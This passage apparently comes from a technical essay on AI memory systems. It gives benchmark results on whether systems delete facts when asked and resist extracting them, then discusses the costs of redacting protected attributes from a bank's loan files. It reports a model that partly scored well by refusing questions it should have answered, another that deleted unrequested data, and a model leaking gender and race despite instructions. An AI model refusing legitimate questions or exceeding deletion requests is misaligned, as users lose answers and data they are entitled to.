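| Full context | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% | 0.7% |
| LangMem | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| A-MEM | 29.5% | 54.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| SimpleMem | 17.9% | 84.7% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 86.7% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| LightMem | 12.9% | 94.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 12.5% | 64.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |

The last column is a strict measure, because a request fails if the system gets even one related question wrong, and there are usually ten or more. A system that got each of ten questions right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of requests if its errors were independent. The scores in the other columns don't depend on that rule, but they are also poor. No system resisted extraction much more than a third of the time.

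In most cases the deletion never happened, so these numbers aren't evidence that deletion fails to stop a fact's influence. The simple retrieval system stored the request to forget as another message. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. LangMem did delete things, but when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna it deleted too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to forget, and kept only 20% of unrelated facts.

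The full-context result counts against the view that only removal works. That model removed nothing and had only the user's request to go on, yet it withheld the fact more often than any of the memory systems, which mostly didn't carry out the deletion command. Its overall score was statistically tied with LangMem's. Part of its success came from refusing to answer questions about things it should have remembered, and it revealed the facts under pressure about two times in three.

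BEMULA uses synthetic conversations and doesn't cover the logs, caches and outside services that a working agent also writes to, where a removed fact could remain.

### What removal costs

A fact has to be found before it can be removed, and the bank's model may not be able to find it. When Christian and Mazor told Qwen2.5-7B to ignore race and gender and let it query a blinded copy of itself, it stated the person's gender outright in 16% of its questions to the copy and race in 8%. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to decide what to do about an expensive address or a school that mostly educates the rich.

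Some sentences contain both a forbidden fact and one that the bank needs. Suppose the file says that the applicant lives rent-free in a building her parents own. The bank needs to know that she pays no rent, because that affects how much she can repay. Deleting the sentence makes her look worse off than she is. Rewriting it as "pays no rent" keeps the useful fact, but a good model may still guess that her parents own the building. No redaction fully solves this problem, and an instruction would be hard to follow too, since the model would have to use half of the sentence and ignore the other half.

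The bank also needs to know the parents' wealth for the guarantor form. It can have one copy of the model decide on the loan from the redacted file and another prepare the form from the full file. The bank then has to pay for two runs and make sure that nothing from the second reaches the first, since even a friendly covering note would break that separation.

Removal is easy to check, because anyone can search the redacted file for the sentence about the parents. Checking whether an instruction worked requires comparing the model's results with a blinded baseline.

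Timing matters more for an agent than for a single decision. If an agent reads the forbidden sentence in the first hour of a six-hour job and nobody notices until the end, a clean restart loses all six hours of work. Keeping the work means searching the agent's notes and drafts for whatever the sentence influenced. A lawyer who has returned a privileged memo but kept the outline written after reading it faces the same problem. Saving a copy of the agent's state before it opens each new document would reduce the loss, but the bank would have to set that up before it knew which document would cause trouble.
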